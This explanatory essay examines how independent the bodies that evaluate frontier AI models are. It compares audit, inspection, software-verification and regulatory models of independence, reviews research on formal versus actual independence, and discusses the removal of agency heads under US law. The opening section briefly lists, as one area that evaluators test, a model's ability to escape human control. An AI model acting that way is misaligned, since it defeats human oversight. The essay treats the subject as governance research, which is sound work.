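# Organisational and functional independence of bodies that evaluate frontier AI models

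## What it means for an AI evaluator to be independent

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A frontier model evaluation is an attempt to measure what such a model can do and how it behaves, mainly where either could cause serious harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the first state body to do this work, named four areas to examine: abilities that would help an attacker, effects on society such as manipulation, weaknesses in a system's safeguards, and abilities that could let a model escape human control. Evaluators use several methods. They put large sets of questions to a model and have another model grade the answers. They give it software tools and set it long tasks, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a computer system. They ask specialists in biology or hacking to test it by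 hand, and they compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine.

Government institutes that test frontier models include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The UK government wanted its institute to supply evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and argued that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. It also said that the institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

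Third-party evaluators, such as the Californian non-profit METR and the London organisation Apollo Research, are separate from both government and the developer, the company that trains the model. They test models under agreements with developers, because only the developer holds a model before its release. Some outsiders work inside a developer as embedded evaluators, with part of the access an employee has. The people who run a test may not have written it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four sources of tests: governments, governments working with contractors, grant-funded third parties, and AI companies.

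Internal evaluation teams consist of a developer's own employees, who test its models. They include red teams, who probe a model as an attacker would. These teams can begin testing while a model is still in training, and they have information about it that outsiders must request. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Thurnherr and colleagues count a company's conflict of interest in assessing its own models among the main difficulties in deciding who should develop evaluations.

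### Organisational and functional independence

An evaluator's independence matters most when it reaches an adverse finding, meaning a result that could delay a release, embarrass a company or a government, or require costly changes. Two sets of arrangements affect whether such a finding becomes public.

An evaluator is organisationally independent when it is structurally separate from those with a stake in its findings. This depends on who appoints its head, who can remove them, who sets its budget, and who employs and houses its staff. An evaluator is functionally independent when it is free to choose its questions and methods, access the model, reach conclusions and publish them.

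Organisational and functional independence can each exist without the other. Kenya's AI Safety Institute is a state body outside every frontier developer, but this did not by itself give it control over how the testing was done when several national institutes jointly tested AI agents in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes Kenya's part in the exercise. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show that Kenyan researchers ran the models. It also does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

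Internal auditors, who check a company's controls and risk management, show the reverse. The company employs and pays them, but IIA-Australia's *Internal Audit Independence Arrangements* (2025) explains that they must be independent of management to do their job. The profession's rules protect their choice of what to examine and what to report.

Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing, data and model access. They add two conditions, the practical ability to run and repeat tests and the institutional continuity to keep doing so. Among twelve African evaluation projects, they found none that had more than partial independence when it controlled the design but not the infrastructure. This is weak evidence because their measure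 of independence already includes being able to continue without risk to one's infrastructure, so a project that depends on someone else's computers can hardly be rated fully independent. They also count philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, because a funder cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period, but grants still run out. Their distinction between designing a test and being able to run it is more useful. AEF-1, a standard for third-party AI evaluations, largely assumes the ability to run tests, since it starts from an evaluator who already has access.

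### Four professional definitions

Other fields have argued about independence for longer, and they do not use the word in the same way.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define independence as freedom from conditions that impair unbiased work, and protect it by splitting the chief auditor's reporting line. The chief auditor reports functionally to the board, which authorises the auditor's appointment and removal, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the auditor without management present. Administratively, the chief auditor usually reports to a member of management, preferably the chief executive. Management remains involved in the chief auditor's pay and appraisal, with the board's input. Despite its name, functional reporting is a matter of organisational independence, because it concerns whom the auditor answers to. The Standards also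 protect functional independence, though they don't use that term. Their list of impairments includes management narrowing the agreed scope, restricting access to records or people, and pressing auditors to suppress or change findings, as well as a budget too small for the agreed work.

Inspection bodies, which check items such as pressure vessels and electrical panels against set requirements, follow ISO/IEC 17020. IAS's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020 Handbook* (2021), a guide from a US accreditation body, sets out the three types in the standard's 2012 edition:

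- A Type A body is a third party. It may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain what it inspects, or belong to a legal entity that does. Common ownership, shared directors and contracts also disqualify it if they could influence the outcome of an inspection.
- A Type B body is an in-house inspectorate, a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that makes or uses the items. It serves only that organisation, and its staff may not take part in the design or manufacture of what they inspect.
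- A Type C body is identifiable within such an organisation but need not be separate, and it may sell inspections to outsiders. The same person should not both make and inspect the same item, unless a regulation allows it.

In March 2026 ISO (2026) reduced the three types to two, Type A and Type non-A, although accreditations under the older edition remain valid until 27 March 2029, according to UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026*. The requirements for non-A bodies closely follow those for the old Type C. If anyone applied the scheme to AI, a developer's separate in-house testing team and a group of model builders who test one another's work would now be in the same class. The new edition also extends the Type A restrictions to "similar competitive items", so a developer that tested a rival's model would not qualify as Type A either.

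Even a Type A body may have to keep its findings confidential. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation authority, reproduces the standard's confidentiality clause, which requires the body to tell its client in advance what it intends to make public. Everything else stays confidential unless the client discloses it or the two agree otherwise. A law or a contract can also require disclosure.

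Software engineers divide independence differently. IEEE 1012 is a standard for verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and serves its purpose. An annex to the edition published by IEEE (2005) defines independence by three parameters. Technical independence requires people who did not develop the software, who form their own understanding of the problem, and who use their own tools or first test any they share with the developer. Managerial independence places the work in a separate organisation, which chooses what to examine, by what techniques and on what schedule, and can submit its findings without the development group's prior approval. Financial independence gives control of the budget to someone other than the developer, so that nobody can obstruct an unwelcome inquiry by withholding funds. Managerial independence thus combines part of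 organisational independence (the separate organisation) with most of functional independence.

IEEE (2025) has since issued a newer edition. *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, still uses the three headings, and NASA's practice shows that independence is always from a particular party. By default, NASA's own verification facility checks the software for the agency's major missions. The checkers have a separate chain of command and budget from the project that built the software, but they belong to the same agency. A project that qualifies for checking but does not receive central funds must pay for the check itself or obtain a waiver, which is hard to reconcile with financial independence. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, call independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of work.

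Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each state to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence and resources, and to separate the regulator's functions effectively from those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The promoter may well be another arm of the same government. Article 8 does not define an effective separation, so a state could still claim to comply if its regulator and promoter shared a minister. A similar problem arises in AI, where the UK government expected its institute to improve safety and thereby "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI in the country.

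These four definitions protect different things, but none of them gives the checker a right to tell the public what it found, so an AI evaluator could meet any one of them without the public learning anything. The internal auditor reports to the board, the software verifier reports to the developers and the programme's managers, the inspector owes confidentiality to the client, and Article 8 does not mention publication.

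### From a question to a published finding

Before an evaluation changes anything, someone has to choose the question, get access to the model, run the test, judge the result, report it, publish it and act on it. An adverse finding can disappear at any of these seven steps, and different arrangements for independence matter at different steps.

Whoever pays for or commissions an evaluation has the most influence over what gets tested. A developer can contract for a test of biological risks and leave out deception, and a ministry can set priorities that suit its own programme. This kind of interference is the hardest to detect because a test that was never run leaves no suppressed result to find. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), gives the choice of risks as one reason why outside evaluators have a legitimacy that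 companies lack.

The developer holds nearly all the power over access to a model, whatever the evaluator's legal standing. It decides whether outsiders see the model before release, for how long, with or without its safeguards, and whether they can examine its internal workings or only its answers. A government institute without legal powers of access depends on the developer's cooperation as much as a small non-profit does, and the developer's internal team has an advantage over both.

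The quality of testing depends on budget, staff and time. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard round with some manual work took one to two weeks of testing, and a full round with expert red-teaming could take several weeks. The Institute did not say how often the quick tests miss something that the slower ones would catch. A developer that allows only ten days of access therefore rules out the most thorough tests, even if it doesn't explicitly forbid them.

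Once a test has produced a result, somebody must decide whether it is bad. Accounting has rules for judging this, but there is much less agreement on what counts as dangerous in AI evaluation, and the AI Security Institute was still working towards defining in advance which results would cross a threshold. Where no threshold exists, an evaluator can soften a conclusion without falsifying any number. Appointment, removal and career prospects matter most here, because a head whom a minister can dismiss, or a researcher who hopes for a job at the developer, has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

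Reporting means telling whoever commissioned or hosts the work. For an internal team the reporting line is decisive, because the first and perhaps only person to hear a finding may be a manager responsible for the launch date. The IEEE annex addresses this risk by requiring the checkers to send findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time. Publishing means telling everyone else, which contracts, official secrecy and rights of prior review can prevent even if the evaluator was free at every earlier step.

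Someone other than the evaluator usually decides how to act on its findings. UK AISI's founding paper left release decisions outside the institute's responsibility, so its findings could only inform the people who make them. That limit may help an evaluator be candid, because one whose verdict automatically blocked a launch would probably face more pressure when reaching it than one who only advises.

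### The chance of discovery times the chance of reporting

A definition from the economics of auditing compresses much of this sequence into two numbers. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, by DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is of high quality. DeAngelo's version suits the question of independence better because it separates not knowing from not telling. As a formula:

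P(found and reported) = P(found) × P(reported, once found)

DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in a client's accounting system and reports it, and connected that quality with the size of the audit firm and the client fees it stands to lose. For AI evaluators, the chance of finding a problem depends mostly on access, skill and time, while the chance of reporting it depends mostly on freedom from pressure.

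Three hypothetical evaluators assess a model that has a dangerous ability. The first is an insider with deep access, but its contract bars it from speaking without the developer's consent. The second is an outsider that can publish anything but has little access. The third has moderate access and moderate freedom to publish.

| Evaluator | Finds the problem | Reports it, once found | Public learns of it | Found but kept quiet |
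|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with a gag | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Free outsider with poor access | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Moderate on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The insider and the outsider are equally likely to inform the public, and the evaluator who is moderate on both factors is more likely to do so than either. Because the factors multiply, improving the weaker one raises the score more. Perfect access would raise the insider's score only from 0.27 to 0.30, while relaxing the limits on what the insider can report, so that the chance of reporting rises from 0.3 to 0.5, would raise it to 0.45. Using the insider and the outsider together also helps. If their successes and failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them informs the public is 1 − 0.73², or about 0.47.

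Silence from either evaluator is equally uninformative. A reader who starts with a 50% estimate that the model has the dangerous ability should lower it only to about 42% after hearing nothing, assuming that neither evaluator ever raises a false alarm. For the developer, the two cases differ greatly. With the insider, if a problem exists, there is a 63% chance that it is known inside the company and hidden from everyone else. That is bad for accountability, though possibly good for safety if the company fixes what it finds.

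The formula has no penalty for false alarms, so an evaluator who declared every model dangerous would get a perfect score. It also treats reporting as all or nothing, although an evaluator can report a finding late or in language so mild that nobody notices. Outsiders can seldom observe either probability, which is why DeAngelo wrote of the market's assessment of them.

The chances of discovery and reporting are also linked in practice, because the developer often controls both. It can offer an outside evaluator deeper access in return for a say over publication. If this raises the chance that the evaluator discovers a problem from 0.3 to 0.9 but cuts the chance that it reports the problem from 0.9 to 0.3, the evaluator learns far more about the model, while the chance that the public hears about the problem stays at 0.27.

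## Whether legal independence produces independent behaviour

A legislature can give an evaluator's head a fixed term, restrict the grounds for dismissal and set aside a separate budget. In DeAngelo's terms, these protections are meant to raise the chance that the evaluator reports what it has found, even when the news is bad. Independence written into a law, charter or contract is called formal independence, and independence shown in behaviour is called actual independence. AI evaluators are too few and too new to measure how closely the two match, but researchers have tried to do so for regulators and central banks.

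### Scoring independence on paper

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted an index for central banks to regulators in general. A researcher reads an agency's statute and answers 21 questions about it, and each answer carries a score from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The questions fall into five dimensions:

- **Status of the head (six questions).** These cover the length of the term, who appoints the head, the grounds for dismissal, whether the head may hold another government office, whether the appointment is renewable, and whether the law requires the head to be independent. A term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.6, and no fixed term 0.
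- **Status of the management board (six questions).** The same questions apply to its members.
- **Relations with government and parliament (four questions).** These ask whether the law declares the agency independent, what it owes the government and parliament by way of reports, and who other than a court can overturn its decisions.
- **Finances and organisation (four questions).** These ask where the budget comes from, who controls it, and who decides on internal structure and staffing.
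- **Powers (one question).** An agency that alone regulates its sector scores 1, and one that only gives advice scores 0.

Each dimension's score is the mean of its answers, and the index is the mean of the five dimensions:

Formal independence = (head + board + relations + finances + powers) / 5

In an invented example, one AI evaluator is a directorate inside a ministry and another is a commission with its own statute. Both test models and advise ministers, who decide what to do about the results.

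| Dimension | Directorate | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Head | No fixed term (0); minister appoints (0) and dismisses at will (0); other government posts with permission (0.5); no limit on renewal (0); no independence requirement (0). **Mean 0.08** | Six-year term (0.8); government and parliament appoint jointly (0.75); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post (1); no renewal (1); independence required (1). **Mean 0.87** |
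| Board | Same terms as the head. **Mean 0.08** | Same terms as the head. **Mean 0.87** |
| Relations | Independence not stated (0); fully accountable to government (0); annual report to parliament for information (0.67); minister can overturn any decision (0). **Mean 0.17** | Independence stated (1); annual reports to government (0.67) and parliament (0.67) for information; only a specialised tribunal can overturn decisions (0.67). **Mean 0.75** |
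| Finances | Government money (0) under government control (0); ministry shares decisions on structure (0.5) and staff (0.5). **Mean 0.25** | Government money and developers' fees (0.5); audit office controls the budget (0.67); commission decides on structure (1) and staff (1). **Mean 0.79** |
| Powers | Advice only. **0** | Advice only. **0** |
| **Index** | **0.12** | **0.66** |

Gilardi scored regulators in five sectors and seven countries, and only six of them would rank above the commission. The Italian and Belgian energy regulators shared the highest score, 0.75. Britain's Food Standards Agency scored 0.41.

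The commission's score depends heavily on weighting the five dimensions equally, a choice Gilardi himself called "unavoidably arbitrary". The single question about powers counts for a fifth of the total, six times as much as the question about dismissing the head. If the commission alone could decide on releases, its score would jump to 0.86, but it would be no freer to report what it found.

The index also measures independence from politicians but not from the regulated companies. An agency funded entirely by industry fees gets the maximum score for its source of funds, so the commission's score would rise slightly, to 0.68, if developers paid its whole budget. An agency with no duty to report to parliament scores higher than one that must. The index does not cover whether an agency can obtain the information it needs or publish what it finds. It therefore mostly measures organisational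 independence, and an AI evaluator could score well even if a developer controlled its access and its publications.

### Law and behaviour among European regulators

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared formal with actual independence at 16 Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. He measured actual independence from politicians by how often people moved between the agency and politics, how often the two were in contact, how far politicians influenced the agency's budget and internal organisation, and whether appointments were partisan. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency a degree of membership in a category such as "formally independent" and tests whether membership is necessary or sufficient for an outcome.

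*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) plots formal against actual independence scores for 16 regulators. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. A one-point rise in the formal score was associated with a 0.37-point rise in the actual score (standard error 0.43), and formal independence explained only 5% of the variation. With so few agencies, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.55 to 1.29, so the data are compatible both with no relationship and with a one-for-one rise. The regulators that were less independent in practice show that a good statute does not guarantee independent behaviour, but the sample is too small to show that statutes have no effect.

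In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied a larger sample of 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries, using a cruder measure of behaviour. They used the dates of office of 321 chief executives to calculate two figures for each agency. Turnover is one divided by the average tenure in years, so an average tenure of five years gives 0.2. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. Low values on both count as actual independence.

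They also rebuilt Gilardi's index, using a statistical model to estimate how well each question separated more independent agencies from less independent ones. They dropped four questions that fitted badly: those on who appoints the head, who appoints the board, reports to parliament, and powers. They regard an agency's powers as separate from its independence. They kept the questions about budgets, but these contributed little. This reflects how statutes vary and does not show that money has little influence on behaviour.

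The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. Once Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law and the number of veto players (the parties or institutions whose agreement a political decision requires), formal independence predicted actual independence with high statistical significance. A plausible explanation is that countries where politicians respect the law less write stronger statutes to compensate, which would hide the statutes' effect in a simple comparison. Gilardi and Maggetti's figures fit this explanation, since the median Italian regulator scored over 0.6 for formal independence and the median German one less than 0.3.

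The effect was modest, however. A rise of one standard deviation in formal independence went with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The same relative improvement in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, went with a rise of about 0.5. Hanretty and Koop calculated that the Greek financial markets regulator would overtake its German counterpart in actual independence only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and also gave the agency the third-highest level of formal independence in the sample.

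The result is also somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, formal independence narrowly missed significance even at the loosest usual threshold. Long tenure is also ambiguous, because a head may stay in office by never displeasing ministers. Hanretty and Koop examined the chief executives who had served twelve years or more and found little sign of subservience, and their turnover measure correlates well (0.67) with Maggetti's count of heads who left early. But neither measure covers what the agency decided or published while the head was in office, which is the behaviour that matters for an evaluator.

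### Central banks

Economists have a longer record to study in central banks. Governments are often tempted to make the central bank finance their spending, which raises inflation, and a bank with enough independence can refuse. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992, *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*) coded the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 legal variables. To measure independence in practice, they recorded how often each bank's governor changed and surveyed specialists, getting usable answers for 23 countries.

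Central banks' legal independence was almost unrelated to their independence in practice. The rank correlation between legal independence and the turnover of governors was 0.000. In the 1980s the median legal independence score was almost the same in industrial and developing countries (0.33 and 0.34), yet governors in developing countries lost their posts far more often. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors customarily offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

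In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. Cukierman and colleagues estimate that the gap between Belgium's legal score in the 1980s (0.17) and West Germany's (0.69) corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points in inflation. In developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors was a strong predictor.

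Cukierman and colleagues then separated the parts of the law and found that limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result in industrial countries. The rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives did not contribute significantly. This is partly to be expected, since lending to the government is one way a central bank causes inflation. Still, the finding suggests that a law may do more by forbidding a specific act that outsiders can check than by protecting the person in charge. For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent would be a statutory duty to publish results by a fixed date.

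Later research has been mixed. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *INFLATION AND CENTRAL BANK INDEPENDENCE*, combined 59 studies in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of why studies' results differ. They found significant publication bias, meaning published results are not a fair sample of all results, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. The choice of indicator did not explain the differences between studies. Turnover looks less reliable on its own. Sturm and de Haan (2001), in *INFLATION IN DEVELOPING COUNTRIES*, found that it was often not significant once they controlled for other influences, and that where it was, the result depended on including countries with high inflation.

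### Cause and effect

Even a real correlation between central bank independence and low inflation may not mean that independence lowers inflation. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* argue that causation could run the other way, because a country whose public wants economic stability may make its central bank independent for that reason.

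Cukierman and colleagues found evidence of causation in both directions. High turnover of governors in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted higher turnover. They estimated that a country with 100% inflation would have 0.27 more changes of governor a year in the following decade than a country with stable prices, or roughly one extra every four years. They describe a vicious circle in which inflation discredits the bank and makes it easier for the government to dominate. Something similar could happen to an evaluator if missing a danger damaged its reputation and gave ministers an excuse to take control of it.

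One way to reduce the problem is to compare each country with itself before and after a reform. Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence* describes such an analysis, which covered 155 countries over half a century and concluded that reforms had been beneficial. The ECB official making the argument works for an independent central bank and so has a stake in the answer. The method controls for a country's permanent features, such as its legal culture, but not for other changes made at the same time as the reform. For example, a government newly determined to bring down inflation might reform the bank and cut its own spending in the same year.

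Where politicians generally obey the law, they are likely to leave agency heads alone and may govern better in other ways, whatever the agency's statute contains. Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law with a World Bank indicator, but a national average cannot capture how politicians treat one particular agency. Copying another country's statute may also not make an agency independent. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti's *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* examined 26 former socialist economies, many of which adopted ambitious central bank laws in the 1990s. The group's average legal independence was well above that of developed economies in the 1980s, but legal independence had no relationship with inflation in the early stages of liberalisation.

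### From prices to test results

These results concern bodies that set interest rates, tariffs and market rules, and the case for their independence is largely that it makes a government's promises more believable. A private company will hesitate to build a power station if it suspects that the next government will force prices down, and it has less to fear if an independent agency regulates prices. Gilardi's data support this explanation, since regulators of economic sectors had considerably more formal independence than those responsible for food and medicines. An AI evaluator reports, for instance, whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Investors' expectations do not affect whether that report is correct, and the evaluator mostly makes no promises about future policy. Governments therefore have less of the motive that led them to protect energy and telecoms regulators.

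Failures of independence are also easier to see in monetary policy than in model evaluation. Statistical offices publish inflation figures regularly, so a central bank that gives in to the government will eventually leave evidence, whereas an evaluator that drops an awkward test or softens a conclusion may leave none. This lack of evidence makes a protective statute harder to enforce, and it would make a study like Hanretty and Koop's much harder to do on evaluators.

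An evaluator's independence from developers matters as much as its independence from ministers, because developers control access to the models. Maggetti suggested that an agency with little independence from politicians should be quite independent of the companies it regulates, because it cannot serve both. If he is right, the reverse may also hold, and a law that freed an evaluator from its minister could leave it more dependent on developers' goodwill. However, he offered this to explain an unexpected result, and Hanretty and Koop did not measure independence from industry.

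In one respect, technical testing may be easier to protect than monetary policy, because a second team with the same access can repeat a test on the same model, while nobody can rerun an economy with a different central bank. An evaluator that expects others to check its work has a reason to be candid even if its legal protection is weak. This incentive exists only if the second team gets access and can publish, and the developer may control both.

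### The rare conflict

Defenders of legal protection can reply that average behaviour is the wrong thing to measure. An agency and its minister want roughly the same thing most of the time, so a rule against political dismissal matters only on the few occasions when they clash.

An average could easily hide the effect of legal independence. Suppose that one evaluation in twenty produces a finding that a minister wants to suppress. A legally protected evaluator reports that finding with a probability of 0.7, and an unprotected one with a probability of 0.2. They behave identically in the other nineteen evaluations. The difference between them is 0.5 in that one evaluation but only 0.025 when averaged over all twenty, which most studies would miss.

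Some evidence fits this argument. Agency heads are especially exposed when the government changes, and Hanretty and Koop's vulnerability measure covers their replacement soon after such a change. Formal independence predicted vulnerability better than it predicted general turnover. On average, 9% of new governments were soon followed by a change of agency head, and this share was about four percentage points lower when formal independence was one standard deviation higher. The support is limited because the result for this measure weakened with a longer time window.

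*National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni, 2022) provides more direct evidence from cases where national politicians wanted to take powers back from regulators. European Union law was a significant obstacle. The European Commission monitored compliance, the threat of legal action deterred some attempts, and new legislation gave regulators more powers and protection. But the law had an enforcer outside the national government. UK AISI and CAISI have no such enforcer, so any protection for them would depend on domestic courts and legislatures.

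Argentina's governors show the limits of the argument about rare conflicts. They had a legal term of four years, yet they offered their resignations when the government changed, which is exactly when a fixed term is meant to protect them. Hanretty and Koop likewise found few clear dismissals among European regulators, because most heads under pressure left before anyone removed them. Protection against dismissal helps only heads who are willing to stay. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) similarly argues that formal safeguards have to shape the daily work of leaders and professional staff, and that a regulator's ability to act independently depends heavily on how it attracts, keeps and motivates them.

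## Who appoints the head of an evaluator and who can remove them

Because heads under pressure often leave before anyone dismisses them, a rule about dismissal has to work together with the other terms of the post. Whoever designs the post has five main decisions to make:

- **Nomination.** A minister or president may choose the head alone, or may need the consent of a legislature. An appointer with a free choice can pick someone who will never need dismissing.
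- **Term.** The head may serve at the appointer's pleasure or for a fixed number of years. If the term is renewable, the appointer gains a hold over the head as the renewal date approaches.
- **Grounds for removal.** The law may allow removal for any reason, or only "for cause", which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct.
- **Procedure.** The law may require notice to the legislature, written reasons or a hearing.
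- **Interim leadership.** An appointer who can install anyone as acting head gets immediate control from a dismissal. If a career deputy takes over automatically, the appointer gains much less.

### The effect of an unused power

A head who expects to lose the job over an adverse finding may soften it, delay it or avoid running the test. The minister then has no reason to dismiss anyone, and outsiders see no sign of conflict.

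Suppose ten heads of evaluators each have one adverse finding. Any of them would lose 10 units by being dismissed, and they value candour differently, from 1 unit for the first to 10 for the last. A head reports the finding only if they value candour more than the expected loss, which is the chance of dismissal times 10.

| Chance of dismissal after reporting | Heads who report | Heads who keep quiet | Expected dismissals |
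|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

In the model, the harshest minister dismisses the fewest people, so a low number of dismissals is poor evidence that heads are free to speak. One dismissal can also silence heads who keep their jobs. If it raises their estimate of the risk of dismissal from 30% to 60%, three who would have reported stay quiet. The model leaves out heads who would lose less by being fired because they would gain a reputation for honesty. It also assumes that heads can judge the risk.

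### Inspectors general and the head of a statistics bureau

Inspectors general audit and investigate US federal agencies from within. The president can remove one for any reason, but since 2022 the law has required 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed, case-specific reasons. Under the same law, the office's first assistant fills a vacancy by default, and the president can instead choose only senior people already working in an inspector general's office.

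In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, citing "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal district judge, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because the president could give Congress the required 30 days' notice and then remove them again. The notice rule therefore did not serve its main purpose, which was to give Congress time to object before an inspector left. A notice rule for the head of an evaluator needs a remedy that still applies after the dismissal, for instance a provision that removal without notice has no legal effect and that the head keeps full authority until the notice period ends.

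The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the official US employment figures. Its commissioner is appointed for four years "unless sooner removed", so the law sets a term but does not protect the commissioner from being removed before it ends. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 the year before.

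The dismissal came too late to affect the July report. Career staff compile the figures, the bureau publishes them on dates set long in advance, and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly ready for release. A president who dislikes a number can therefore dismiss the commissioner afterwards but cannot easily prevent its publication. The head of an AI evaluator has more discretion, because few thresholds define a dangerous result and few results have a fixed publication date. The threat of dismissal could more easily influence what the evaluator reports and when.

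A dismissal can also leave nobody in charge. In April 2026 the White House removed every member of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research. According to Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026), the agency then had no board, director or deputy director, and the White House did not explain the removals until three days later.

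### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until 2026, US law gave the members of some commissions stronger protection against removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. A statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

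On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in one president, that other officers exercise this power on the president's behalf, and that the president can answer for them only if free to remove them. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners. After the 1935 decision, Congress had created many other agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

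For-cause protection survives in a few places, but its boundaries are unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases in-house or sue in federal court. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court sided with a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook*. The report reads that decision as upholding the governors' for-cause protection because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) stresses that the decision was narrow, because it turned on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case before firing her. An AI evaluator founded in the 2020s could not claim a history comparable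 to the Federal Reserve's. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule against for-cause protection.

The Supreme Court accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The powers of a body that only tests models and publishes results look closer to the second kind. But the Court was quoting an older case about powers that assist Congress in making laws, so this argument would suit an evaluator that reports to Congress better than one inside the Commerce Department.

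Congress could also try to give the director of CAISI a protected term as an "inferior officer", meaning an officer who works under a superior whom the president appoints. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some inferior officers appointed by department heads, and that *Slaughter* did not expressly decide whether Congress can still do so. The attempt would be more likely to succeed if the director had narrow duties and made no policy.

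Under American law, an evaluator that can only test and report has a better claim to protection from removal by the president than one that can order a developer to hand over a model or block the model's release. But without those powers, it depends more on developers' goodwill and must ask them for access.

Even the notice rule for inspectors general is now less secure. Slaughter argued that Congress may reasonably require the president to remove some officers only for certain causes and "through certain processes", and the majority rejected that argument. But the majority did not rule on notice requirements, and a 30-day delay restricts a president much less than a list of permitted reasons does.

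### The heads of AI evaluators

None of the main government institutes gives its head the kind of protection that FTC commissioners had.

| Post | Who appoints | Term | Main ways to end the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, UK AISI | UK government, as an official post | No statutory term | Reassignment, promotion or dismissal as an official |
| Director, CAISI | US Commerce Department, without Senate confirmation | No fixed term | Dismissal or a request to resign |
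| Head, EU AI Office | European Commission | No statutory term | Reassignment, or retirement "in the interests of the service" |
| Member, EU scientific panel | European Commission | 24 months, renewable | Non-renewal |

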